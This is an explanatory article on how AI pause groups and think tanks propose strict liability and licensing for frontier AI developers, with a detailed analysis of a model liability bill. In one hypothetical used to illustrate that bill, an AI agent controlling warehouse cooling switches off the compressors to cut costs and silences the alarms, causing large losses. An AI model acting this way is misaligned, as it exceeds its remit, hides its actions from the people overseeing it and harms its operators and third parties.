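# Strict liability and licensing of frontier AI developers as demands of the pause movement

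## Liability, licensing and the call for a pause

Strict liability and licensing are legal tools for dealing with dangerous activities. Strict liability makes people pay for the harm their activity causes even if they took all reasonable care, and licensing requires them to get the government's permission before they start. Since 2023, groups that want to pause development of the most capable AI systems have also campaigned for both tools, as lesser measures, to be applied to the few companies that build those systems. Neither tool bans AI development, but supporters, critics and the companies disagree about how much of it would continue if governments adopted them.

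### Permission beforehand, payment afterwards

Suppose a contractor is blasting rock for a road. Town officials could require a permit, inspect her plans and refuse if houses are too close. Or they could allow the blasting and let anyone she injures sue. The permit applies before anyone is hurt, and it works even if she has no money to pay damages. A lawsuit comes only after someone is hurt, but the prospect of one gives her a reason to be careful, and relying on lawsuits leaves decisions about the blasting to her, the person who knows most about it.

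Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, sort the options for AI in much the same way. Governments can set safety rules in advance, punish companies that break them, or rely on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Licensing is a demanding kind of advance rule because a company must ask permission first.

Now suppose the contractor warns the neighbors, closes the street and covers the charge with heavy mats, but a stone still clears the barrier and breaks a passer-by's leg, which costs him $80,000 in treatment and lost wages. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, he has to show that she failed to take reasonable care. She did take reasonable care, so he bears the $80,000 himself. Under strict liability, he has to show that her blast caused the injury but not that she was careless, and she pays. In *Your AI Breaks It?*,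 the law professor Weil gives blasting and keeping a pet tiger as examples of strict liability in existing law. Lawyers class both as abnormally dangerous activities, which remain risky however careful people are. Weil thinks courts should put the development of the most advanced AI in the same class.

Weil's reasoning explains why strict liability appeals to people who want AI development to slow down. In a negligence case, the court looks at how someone carried out an activity, and seldom at whether they should have done it at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, Weil points out, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk. It won't weigh the value of his trip against the danger it posed to others. Similarly, an AI company that runs all the standard tests before a release would probably escape liability for a later misuse, even if its engineers doubted that the safeguards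 would hold. Strict liability attaches a cost to the decision to go ahead, so a company might wait or not build the system.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors consider the ordinary negligence rule rather stronger. They argue that it already exposes developers to considerable liability, for instance if a company releases a model without checking how criminals could use it. In 2024, though, they could find little if any case law on general-purpose models, so both readings were predictions about what judges would do.

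Joint and several liability addresses a different problem, harm caused by more than one party. Suppose a drilling firm had helped the contractor by boring the holes for the charges, and a court found both responsible for the broken leg. Under joint and several liability, the passer-by can collect the whole $80,000 from either of them. Whichever one pays must then try to recover a share from the other. If the drilling firm has gone bankrupt, the contractor, rather than the passer-by, bears the loss of the firm's share. With AI, the two parties might be the company that trained a model and the business that built a product on it.

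Whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation depends on what one thinks regulators can know and what companies can pay. Weil favors liability because developers understand their own systems far better than any official does, and because nobody has yet solved the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. He doubts that a regulator could write rules that ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level of capability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, because lawsuits take years, victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. They give tort law a supporting role, most useful while no proper regulation exists. The two positions overlap, since Weil also accepts that government approval may be needed as a backstop if small accidents are unlikely to give warning of large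 ones.

### What makes a rule a license

Under a licensing system, a company must get an official's approval before it acts, and the official may refuse. A government can require a training license before a developer trains a model, or a deployment license before it releases or uses a trained one. Several American states now regulate advanced AI, but none of the duties described below requires this kind of prior approval.

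Some of these duties amount to registration, through which a government learns who is operating. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The largest developers will have to file a statement of their names, addresses and main owners and renew it every two years. This is much closer to registering a company than to getting permission to build. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

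Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), developers must report a critical safety incident to the government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's ordinary deadline is 72 hours. California also requires developers to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so a company can publish the report and release the model on the same day without anyone's approval.

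Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the only American jurisdiction to require independent third-party audits of AI labs' safety practices (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The auditor assesses how a company manages safety but does not decide whether it may release a particular model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

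Voluntary testing places fewer legal demands on companies. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a system for giving the government early access to new models, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Developers can decline to take part without breaking the law. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights a clause in which the administration disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

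A power to block releases comes much closer to a license. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering such a power in September 2026, with a right for companies to challenge a decision in federal court. A blocking power differs from a license in that a release goes ahead unless officials step in, rather than waiting for their approval. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through under a blocking power but delay them under a license. The negotiators had not published a text, so the details could still have changed.

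### The 2023 letter and the pause movement

The campaign for a pause began with the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on March 22, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general, and their list of longer-term reforms already included liability for harm that AI causes.

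The demands for strict liability and licensing both date from the movement's first year. While the companies kept training larger models, the institute continued its policy work. Three weeks after the letter, it published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which recommended strict liability among other measures for governments to adopt whether or not the labs paused. In October, the institute and the youth organization Encode Justice wrote *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), which asked leading members of Congress for a federal licensing system.

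A protest group also took its name from the letter. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), PauseAI has since grown into an international movement with local chapters, and the Future of Life Institute has become its largest single funder. Holly Elmore leads a separate organization, PauseAI US. Two former participants started Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over illegal civil disobedience, which they favored and PauseAI rejected.

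### Who counts as a frontier developer

Nobody could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant for a model that did not yet exist. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the total amount of computation in training, which most researchers then regarded as a good proxy for a model's power. A compute threshold is a set amount of this computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold refers to the total number of operations, not their speed.

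California's threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. The count includes both the original training run and later rounds, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are classed as large and have the heaviest duties. New York adopted the same figures. PauseAI (2024) sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, with alternative tests based on a model's size and expected abilities.

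Campaigners favour compute thresholds partly for practical reasons. In its April 2023 brief, the Future of Life Institute argued that governments can monitor computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because it is measurable and a few suppliers dominate the market for advanced chips. Outsiders can also estimate who uses it, and Epoch AI now publishes figures for five of the leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

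Cost also keeps the list of targets short. Van der Merwe and his co-authors wrote in 2024 of a "handful of companies" and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Reuters report of September 2026 listed only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with the most advanced models. Three or four companies are easier to campaign against, and to inspect, than a whole industry. But the hardware is less concentrated than the models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably accounted for under half. Most of the remaining chips do other work, but a rule that named only today's leaders would leave a great deal of computing power uncovered.

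A fixed threshold also covers different kinds of models over time. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably crossed 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model may pose systemic risks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. By then, the threshold would cover many developers well behind the frontier. But as training methods improve, a dangerous model may also need less computation and fall below the threshold. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less. California has provided for such changes by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

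### Pauses by order and pauses in effect

People use the word "pause" for several kinds of halt. A moratorium lasts for a set time, such as the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, after which work may resume. A conditional pause lasts until a condition is met. PauseAI wants training above its threshold to stop until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) makes proof of safety to independent evaluators the condition, and also asks that companies be legally responsible for harm. A permanent ban has neither an end date nor a condition. Stop AI seeks such a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks.

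A conditional pause can amount to a ban. PauseAI accepts that there may be no way to control the systems whose training it wants to pause, and in that case it would never allow anyone to train them. Licensing can have the same effect. If developers must prove that a model is safe before training it, and none can, the licensing office will reject every application and training will stop, even though legislators never voted for a halt.

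Such a result is a de facto pause, in which a rule halts the training or release of more capable models without ordering a halt. Weil compares this to nuclear power, which the United States never banned. He believes that capped liability combined with strict safety regulation "almost entirely stifled" its development. He makes the point in passing and doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of construction costs or weak demand, so the case shows what a de facto pause might look like but not how often rules cause one.

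Strict liability or licensing could stop, slow or shift frontier AI development. Development stops if companies no longer train or release models more capable than those that already exist. It slows if such models arrive later than they otherwise would have. It shifts if companies move money and staff to systems that the rule doesn't cover, such as the narrow tools for diagnosing cancer that PauseAI would leave alone. A single rule can affect different activities differently. For example, a deployment license might stop releases while the company keeps training stronger models and using them in-house. A company might also move to a country with looser rules, as Weil warns, and continue frontier development there at the same pace. Slowing is the hardest effect to detect, because detecting it requires estimating when a model would have appeared without the rule.

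## What the campaign platforms ask for

The groups that want frontier AI development halted disagree about what licensing and liability are for. Some make licensing part of the pause, with an agency deciding who may train which models. PauseAI also treats liability as a way to slow companies down. The Future of Life Institute has proposed both measures as rules that governments could adopt without a pause, and Stop AI supports neither.

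PauseAI and Stop AI are grassroots organizations that recruit volunteers and hold protests. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Existential Risk Observatory are policy institutes that draft laws and treaties and try to persuade politicians to adopt them.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

In public, PauseAI campaigns for a single measure, a pause secured by an international treaty. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement "cannot rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They leave most of the drafting to institutes such as ControlAI and MIRI and see their own job as showing politicians that voters care. At a conference they held in Brussels in February 2026, a member of the European Parliament agreed with them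 but asked for more public support.

They also call the pause "an instrument" and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They think an organized group of worried voters would help any serious safety policy. That could include a licensing bill, though volunteers who joined to stop AI development might see it as a defeat.

The February 2025 version of PauseAI's proposal calls for an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to approve new training runs above a certain size, for example a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The agency would also approve deployments, after outside testers had checked for dangerous capabilities.

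A developer may train a larger general-purpose model only if its safety "can be guaranteed". This rule covers any model that has more than a trillion parameters, uses more than 10^25 operations in training or is likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee, which would be required in addition to the permission that even a model with five billion parameters would need.

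PauseAI has changed the wording of its demands over time. In October 2024, it asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. Four months later, it asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems and a treaty process that no single country could veto. By April 2026, it had named the agency the AI Safety Agency. It had also proposed letting a large enough coalition of countries block a developer from deploying a superhuman system even if it was safe, for instance because the countries objected to its instructions or values.

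Liability takes up much less of the proposal. In the February 2025 version, PauseAI asks governments to hold a model's creators liable for criminal acts committed with it. This request appears under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", next to a ban on training with copyrighted material. If a thief used a model to break into a bank's computers and steal $2 million, the developer would be liable, but PauseAI doesn't specify whether that means paying damages or facing prosecution, or whether careful safeguards would be a defense. The rule wouldn't apply if the same model shut down a power grid by mistake, with no criminal involved. It is therefore narrower than strict liability for all the harm a model causes, although it covers small crimes as well as catastrophes.

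A document PauseAI US (2024) issued that September links to PauseAI's proposal. But da Rui and Fournes stress that the two groups differ in approach, so the link is weak evidence of what PauseAI US now thinks about licenses or liability.

Stop AI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, destroy the existing ones and disband the companies devoted to building them. The group doesn't argue against licensing or liability by name. But it holds that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe, so on its view no applicant could honestly meet a safety test. It also wants a federal AI agency whose members must believe that controlling such a system is impossible, which would give them no reason to approve an application.

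Stop AI also proposes far stricter compute limits than anyone else. It would start with a cap of 10^25 operations and then lower it to 10^12, which a chip performing 10^15 operations a second would reach in a thousandth of a second. It would rule out almost any useful neural network, including the specialized tools the group hopes to spare. Stop AI compares the lower cap to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it seems to have confused a speed with a total, since its figure for Watson is in operations per second.

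### Licenses inside a ban

ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers in Britain, North America and Germany, has the most detailed licensing plan of these groups. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its undated brief for American lawmakers, proposes three licenses. A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations and would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down. Data centers and cloud providers would need a compute license if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A business building a product on a licensed model would need an application license, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product resembled one it had already approved and added no significant capabilities.

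The compute license would reach well beyond the frontier developers. About a hundred of the chips in the earlier example could perform 10^17 operations a second, but they would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. ControlAI asks even fairly small suppliers to track their hardware and identify their customers, so that a developer can't evade the training license by renting machines from several suppliers.

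Even with one of these licenses, a company could not build an AI that surpasses people in general tasks, or one that improves other AIs. It also could not develop a system without a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system's risk is below a stated level. The ban on AIs improving AIs would affect current work as well as future systems. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute called for pressure on companies to limit their use of AI to improve AI, which suggests that companies were already doing this.

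ControlAI's plan relies on officials and has no rule on liability for harm. In the version for other countries, a regulator could revoke an offender's licenses, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges against it. ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases, the first devoted to safety.

More recently, ControlAI has put the ban first, drafting a British bill to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to monitor and restrict the steps leading to it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported in September that the Labour politician Alex Sobel was to introduce it as a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law without government support. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary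 outreach* reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed its campaign statement by May. But the statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a politician could sign while opposing licenses.

MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes stricter limits. Under the treaty described in its *Summary* (2026), governments would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. They would also prohibit using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so training any model covered by California's law would be illegal. The treaty would also cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 advanced chips. Sixteen chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about two years to reach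 10^24 operations.

Under Article II of a draft treaty published with a book by two of MIRI's leaders, governments must assume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the limits without the international agency's explicit authorization. They don't have to prove the developer's intent.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that would by default let development above a compute threshold continue under audit. According to the group's summary of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, auditors would examine the models, the developers' security and how they run their companies. An international network of government safety institutes would have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but developers would not need a license from it. If the evidence about a model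 is unclear, PauseAI's agency would have to refuse permission to train it, while the Observatory's institutes would have to decide whether that evidence justifies a halt.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in Congress published by Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body is operating and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. A slow-moving agency would therefore prolong the pause. A separate part of the bill would ban superintelligence.

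### The Future of Life Institute's proposals

Most of the Future of Life Institute's detailed proposals don't depend on a pause. Its April 2023 brief proposes requiring developers to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before deploying a powerful model. Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power, which comes close to a training license.

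The brief also recommended strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI, and joint and several liability for developers and the businesses that deploy their models with permission. However, the institute explained that liability should put a cost on "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence. If a company carried out every sensible test and its model still caused $50 million in damage, it would owe the full amount under strict liability but nothing under a negligence standard.

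The explicit demand for licensing came the following month, after the Center for AI Safety released a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called for national licensing of the most powerful systems, with audits of a developer's safety practices before large training runs. Developers would also have to prove that a system was suitable for deployment.

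In an October 2023 joint letter to Congress, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute supported a federal licensing system similar to one proposed by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its likely benefits exceeded its risks. A model with no dangerous abilities could therefore be refused a license because it discriminated between job applicants. The letter proposed no liability rule and didn't ask for a pause. It also suggested an agency like the one that oversees car safety, which is an odd choice for licensing because American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for approval to sell them.

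The institute described both measures in most detail in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), its reply to a plan by a group of senators. Developers would need a license to distribute an advanced model, and independent auditors could prohibit a release. The institute wanted any one of several criteria to trigger this process, such as 10^25 operations, 100 billion parameters or two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data.

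The token trigger would have caught much smaller models than the others. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and token. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of data:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 operations

That is about a seventieth of the compute trigger, yet the developer would need an audit and a license. The institute said it wanted to spare smaller developers, so lawmakers would have had to raise or drop the token figure.

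The institute proposed two levels of liability, based on how much computation was used to train the model. For example, a criminal might use a model to disable a hospital's computers, costing the hospital $40 million. If the developer trained the model with more than 10^25 operations, it would be strictly liable, whatever precautions it had taken. If it used between 10^23 and 10^25, the court would presume that it had been careless, and the developer could avoid liability by proving that it had taken reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence, the hospital would have to prove carelessness, which is hard when the developer holds all the test records.

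The institute justified the upper level by treating the development of such models as an abnormally dangerous activity. It said that under existing law, such an activity must create a serious and foreseeable risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. On the first condition, it pointed out that AI executives themselves had warned of catastrophe. On the second, it argued that only a handful of companies could afford to train such models. That argument gets weaker as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI forecasts more than a hundred models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which would make the activity look considerably more common.

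The institute has since called for a longer and more demanding halt but a narrower liability law. In 2025 it proposed prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it, whereas in 2023 it had requested a six-month halt. Unlike its 2024 proposal, the model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers only catastrophic harm from models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

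In March 2026 the institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement of 33 principles that would hold developers responsible for defects, false claims about what a system can do and inadequate safety measures. Liability for inadequate measures depends on what a company failed to do, so it is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The declaration also calls for independent safety standards and criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. It would ban superintelligence until scientists confirm that it can be built safely and the public approves (The Mainstream, 2026).

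### The platforms compared

| Platform | Scope | Permission | Liability | Relation to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, February 2025 | Training runs above about a billion parameters; stricter rules above 10^25 operations | International agency approves training and deployment | Creators answer for crimes committed with their models | Permission is part of the pause; liability slows development |
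| Stop AI, undated | Models at GPT-4's level or above | None available | None | Permanent ban |
| ControlAI, undated | Training above 10^25 operations, large data centers, products built on licensed models | National licenses for all three | None | Licenses operate under a ban on superintelligence |
| MIRI, May 2026 | Training above 10^22 operations | Monitoring, then prohibition above 10^24 | Relies on prohibition | The treaty is itself a halt |
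| Existential Risk Observatory, 2025 | Models above a compute threshold | Safety institutes can stop development | Relies on audits | Pause if the institutes find the risk unacceptable |
| Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | General-purpose and other high-risk AI | Certificate before deployment; risk assessment before large-scale computing | Strict; joint and several | Usable with or without a pause |
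| Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, October 2023 | General-purpose AI and risky specialized uses | Federal license before deployment | None | No pause requested |
| Future of Life Institute, June 2024 | Advanced general-purpose AI | License before distribution | Strict above 10^25 operations; presumed negligence above 10^23 | Usable without a pause |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | AI companies in general | Independent safety standards | Defects, false claims and inadequate safety; criminal penalties for executives | Accompanies a ban on superintelligence |

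PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all propose official permission or monitoring as a way to carry out a halt, because someone has to decide which training runs fall within a limit. The Observatory would have the same system ready before any halt began. PauseAI's liability rule is better described as a step toward a pause, since it would slow companies down but still allow them to train.

The Future of Life Institute's proposals of 2023 and 2024 come closest to a substitute for a halt, because a government could have adopted them and let training continue under their conditions. But the institute didn't present them as a reason to give up on a halt, and a legislator who accepted the licensing letter would still have faced the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence two years later. This makes it doubtful that companies would benefit from agreeing to licensing, since doing so wouldn't end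 the campaign against them.

Campaigners also cite opinion polls, but the questions they quote concern stopping or limiting AI. Stop AI cites a September 2023 AI Policy Institute survey in which 63% of Americans chose the answer "Yes, regulators should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence." People who wanted a ban, a license or a treaty could all choose that answer. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters responded to pairs of opposing statements, and the institute reported support for holding AI companies accountable for harm. A voter content with the existing negligence rule could also support that.

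## How strict liability for catastrophic harm would work

The campaign's most detailed text on strict liability is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) of July 2026, a model bill that state legislatures can copy, fill in and pass. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause and leave smaller harms under existing law.

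Suppose a state has passed the Act. In March 2028, a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. A start-up with 12 employees fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on records from refrigerated warehouses and sells the result as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. A warehouse company puts the agent in charge of cooling at 200 sites. Over a holiday weekend in October 2029, the agent cuts the electricity bill by switching off the compressors, and it also silences the alarms. The shutdown spoils $1.1 billion of food and medicine and causes $100 million of damage to the cooling machinery. The owners of the goods and machinery seek compensation for the $1.2 billion loss.

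### Which companies the ARCH Act covers

The owners can use the Act only against a frontier developer, which is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The developer in this case qualifies because it used 2 × 10^26 operations, but the start-up doesn't, since its fine-tuning took perhaps 10^22, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. A parent company also counts if it manages the developer's AI work from day to day, but a passive investor doesn't.

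The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, applies the 10^26 figure to the model, but the bill applies it to the company. A company that has done one run of that size is therefore liable for its smaller models too, if they can cause a catastrophe. But a company that built an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and had never done a larger run, would owe nothing under the Act for the same spoiled goods.

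Under the bill, a frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of thinking, such as language and planning, and must be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The second requirement is easy to meet after a catastrophe, since a model that has destroyed $1.2 billion of property was capable of it. The developer's better argument is that the warehouse agent falls under an exclusion for models built and used for a single well-defined task. The owners would answer that the underlying model can still write essays and computer code. The wording of the exclusion favors neither side, because it refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

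### Thresholds for a catastrophe

Any one of four kinds of harm is enough:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The Act makes a developer strictly liable for every death if its model kills 100 people, but gives the families no claim if it kills 99. If courts awarded $5 million per death, the hundredth death would raise the developer's liability under the Act from nothing to $500 million. The Act also doesn't combine different kinds of harm, so an accident that killed 99 people, seriously injured 499 and destroyed $900 million of property would miss all three numerical thresholds. The victims could still sue for negligence, since the Act leaves other law in place.

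With a threshold like this, the outcome of the warehouse case would depend on how the court measured the damage. The owners value the medicine at its sale price. If the court used the cost of making it, and that reduced total damage to $950 million, the claim under the Act would fail. The bill also doesn't define damage to property. If $900 million of the loss were spoiled goods and broken machines and $300 million were lost sales, a judge who counted only physical damage would dismiss the claim.

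Deaths and injuries also add up over any 12 months, across all of one developer's models. If 60 people died in March and 45 in November, the total of 105 would qualify. The families of those who died in March would have no claim under the Act until the November deaths. This rule could cover harms that few people would call a catastrophe. If families proved that a company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the company would be strictly liable for all of them.

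The infrastructure clause has no numerical threshold. It borrows a federal definition, which covers systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health, but it doesn't specify how long a disruption must last or how many people it must affect. A judge would have to decide whether a power cut to 3,000 homes for an afternoon was "significant". Victims who fell short of the other thresholds would have a strong reason to rely on this clause. The warehouse owners, for example, could argue that storing a region's medicine counts as critical infrastructure, even if they lost only $950 million.

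### What the owners still have to prove

The owners have to prove causation, and strict liability makes only part of that easier. They don't have to prove that the developer was careless or that its model was defective, and the developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

Under negligence, an injured person must show that a lack of care caused the harm. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that skipped some safety tests before its model gave someone dangerous advice. The victim would have to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard to prove because nobody can easily trace what happens inside these models. Weil regards this difficulty as a reason for strict liability, which doesn't require that proof.

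The owners would still have to show that the agent, rather than a faulty sensor or a tired engineer, switched off the compressors, and that the agent came from this developer's model. Here, the warehouse company's logs and the start-up's records would probably be enough to establish both.

A cyberattack would be much harder to trace, because a criminal can run a downloaded model on his own computer and investigators may never learn which model he used. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access through its own servers can log what users do. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that the need to prove causation rewards companies for releasing their weights, which is the riskier way to release a model. He thinks strict liability would make this worse. Under negligence, releasing the weights without a good reason could itself count as careless, which gives the developer some reason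 to hold back. Strict liability removes that reason, because carelessness no longer matters, but the developer still benefits from being hard to identify.

The ARCH Act does little to help victims prove which model an attacker used. It contains no duty to keep records and no presumption in the victim's favor. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", but it is referring to a developer's carelessness or a defect in its model. Victims may be equally unable to see which model was used.

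Strict liability could even make it harder for victims to prove causation. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz*, a 1998 case, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. If carelessness is no longer at issue, judges might apply the ordinary causation standard more strictly, though Ramakrishnan admits that this is speculative.

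### Several developers and open weights

The Act imposes joint and several liability on frontier developers in what it calls the chain of development. Suppose a second frontier developer had improved the original model's planning and released its own version, which the start-up then used. The owners could collect the full $1.2 billion from either developer. If the original developer paid and the court found it 70% responsible for the harm, it could recover $360 million from the other. A court can exclude from liability a company whose contribution was too remote from the harm.

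A developer that releases weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release, including harm from models that others derive from its own. The warehouse accident happened 19 months after the release, so it is covered. An accident in April 2033 would not be covered, even though the downloaded copies would still work and the developer could not recall them.

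The developer can also use the word "foreseeable" as a defense, by arguing that nobody would have expected a warehouse agent to silence its own alarms. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept", and note that courts sometimes label a harm unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. The Act's general rule doesn't require foreseeability and has no five-year limit, so, read literally, the Act would give a company that publishes its weights a lighter duty than one that keeps them private.

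The owners might invoke the general rule to avoid both limits, since the chain of development includes companies that release weights. The developer would reply that the specific rule replaces the general one. The institute's summary supports the developer, because it describes liability for open weights as lasting five years.

### Exempt companies, void contracts and enforcement

Only frontier developers can be liable under the Act. The exemptions cover businesses that use models or build products on them, as well as distributors, cloud providers, ordinary users, suppliers of tools and data, and universities. A company loses its exemption if it is under common management with a frontier developer in the chain. The start-up and the warehouse company are independent, so neither owes anything under the Act.

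The owners could sue both under ordinary negligence law, perhaps because the start-up had let its agent control the alarms. But a company with 12 employees is unlikely to have much of the $1.2 billion. In practice, the developer would pay, even if the start-up's fine-tuning had introduced the fault. The Act lets the developer recover shares only from other responsible developers.

The Future of Life Institute defends this arrangement by pointing out that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses with little ability to test a model. The Act would make such terms unenforceable, so the developer could not make the start-up cover its losses, even if the start-up had agreed to do so in return for using the model.

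Read literally, this clause would also void the developer's liability insurance. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer, which is what a liability insurer agrees to do. A court might limit the clause to the business contracts the institute had in mind, but a legislature that wanted developers to carry insurance would be wise to rewrite it.

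Victims can sue individually or in a class action, and a developer can't use its terms of service to force them into private arbitration. They have six years to sue after discovering the injury, so the owners could wait until October 2035. The bill gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm". A developer might argue that a grocer who lost $3 million hasn't suffered a catastrophe, though a court would probably let each victim of the larger event sue for their own loss.

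The state's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no upper limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't explain how to count violations. If the warehouse accident counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be less than half a percent of the damage. The attorney general can also seek an injunction, a court order that could, for example, require the developer to stop distributing the model.

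### Strict liability for certain kinds of system

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different rule 16 months before the ARCH Act, writing for himself rather than the institute. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would apply strict liability to any harm, however small, from a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. He would treat creating and operating such systems as abnormally dangerous, and would make all responsible parties jointly and severally liable. If such a system spoiled an $80,000 truckload of vaccines, its developer would owe the $80,000.

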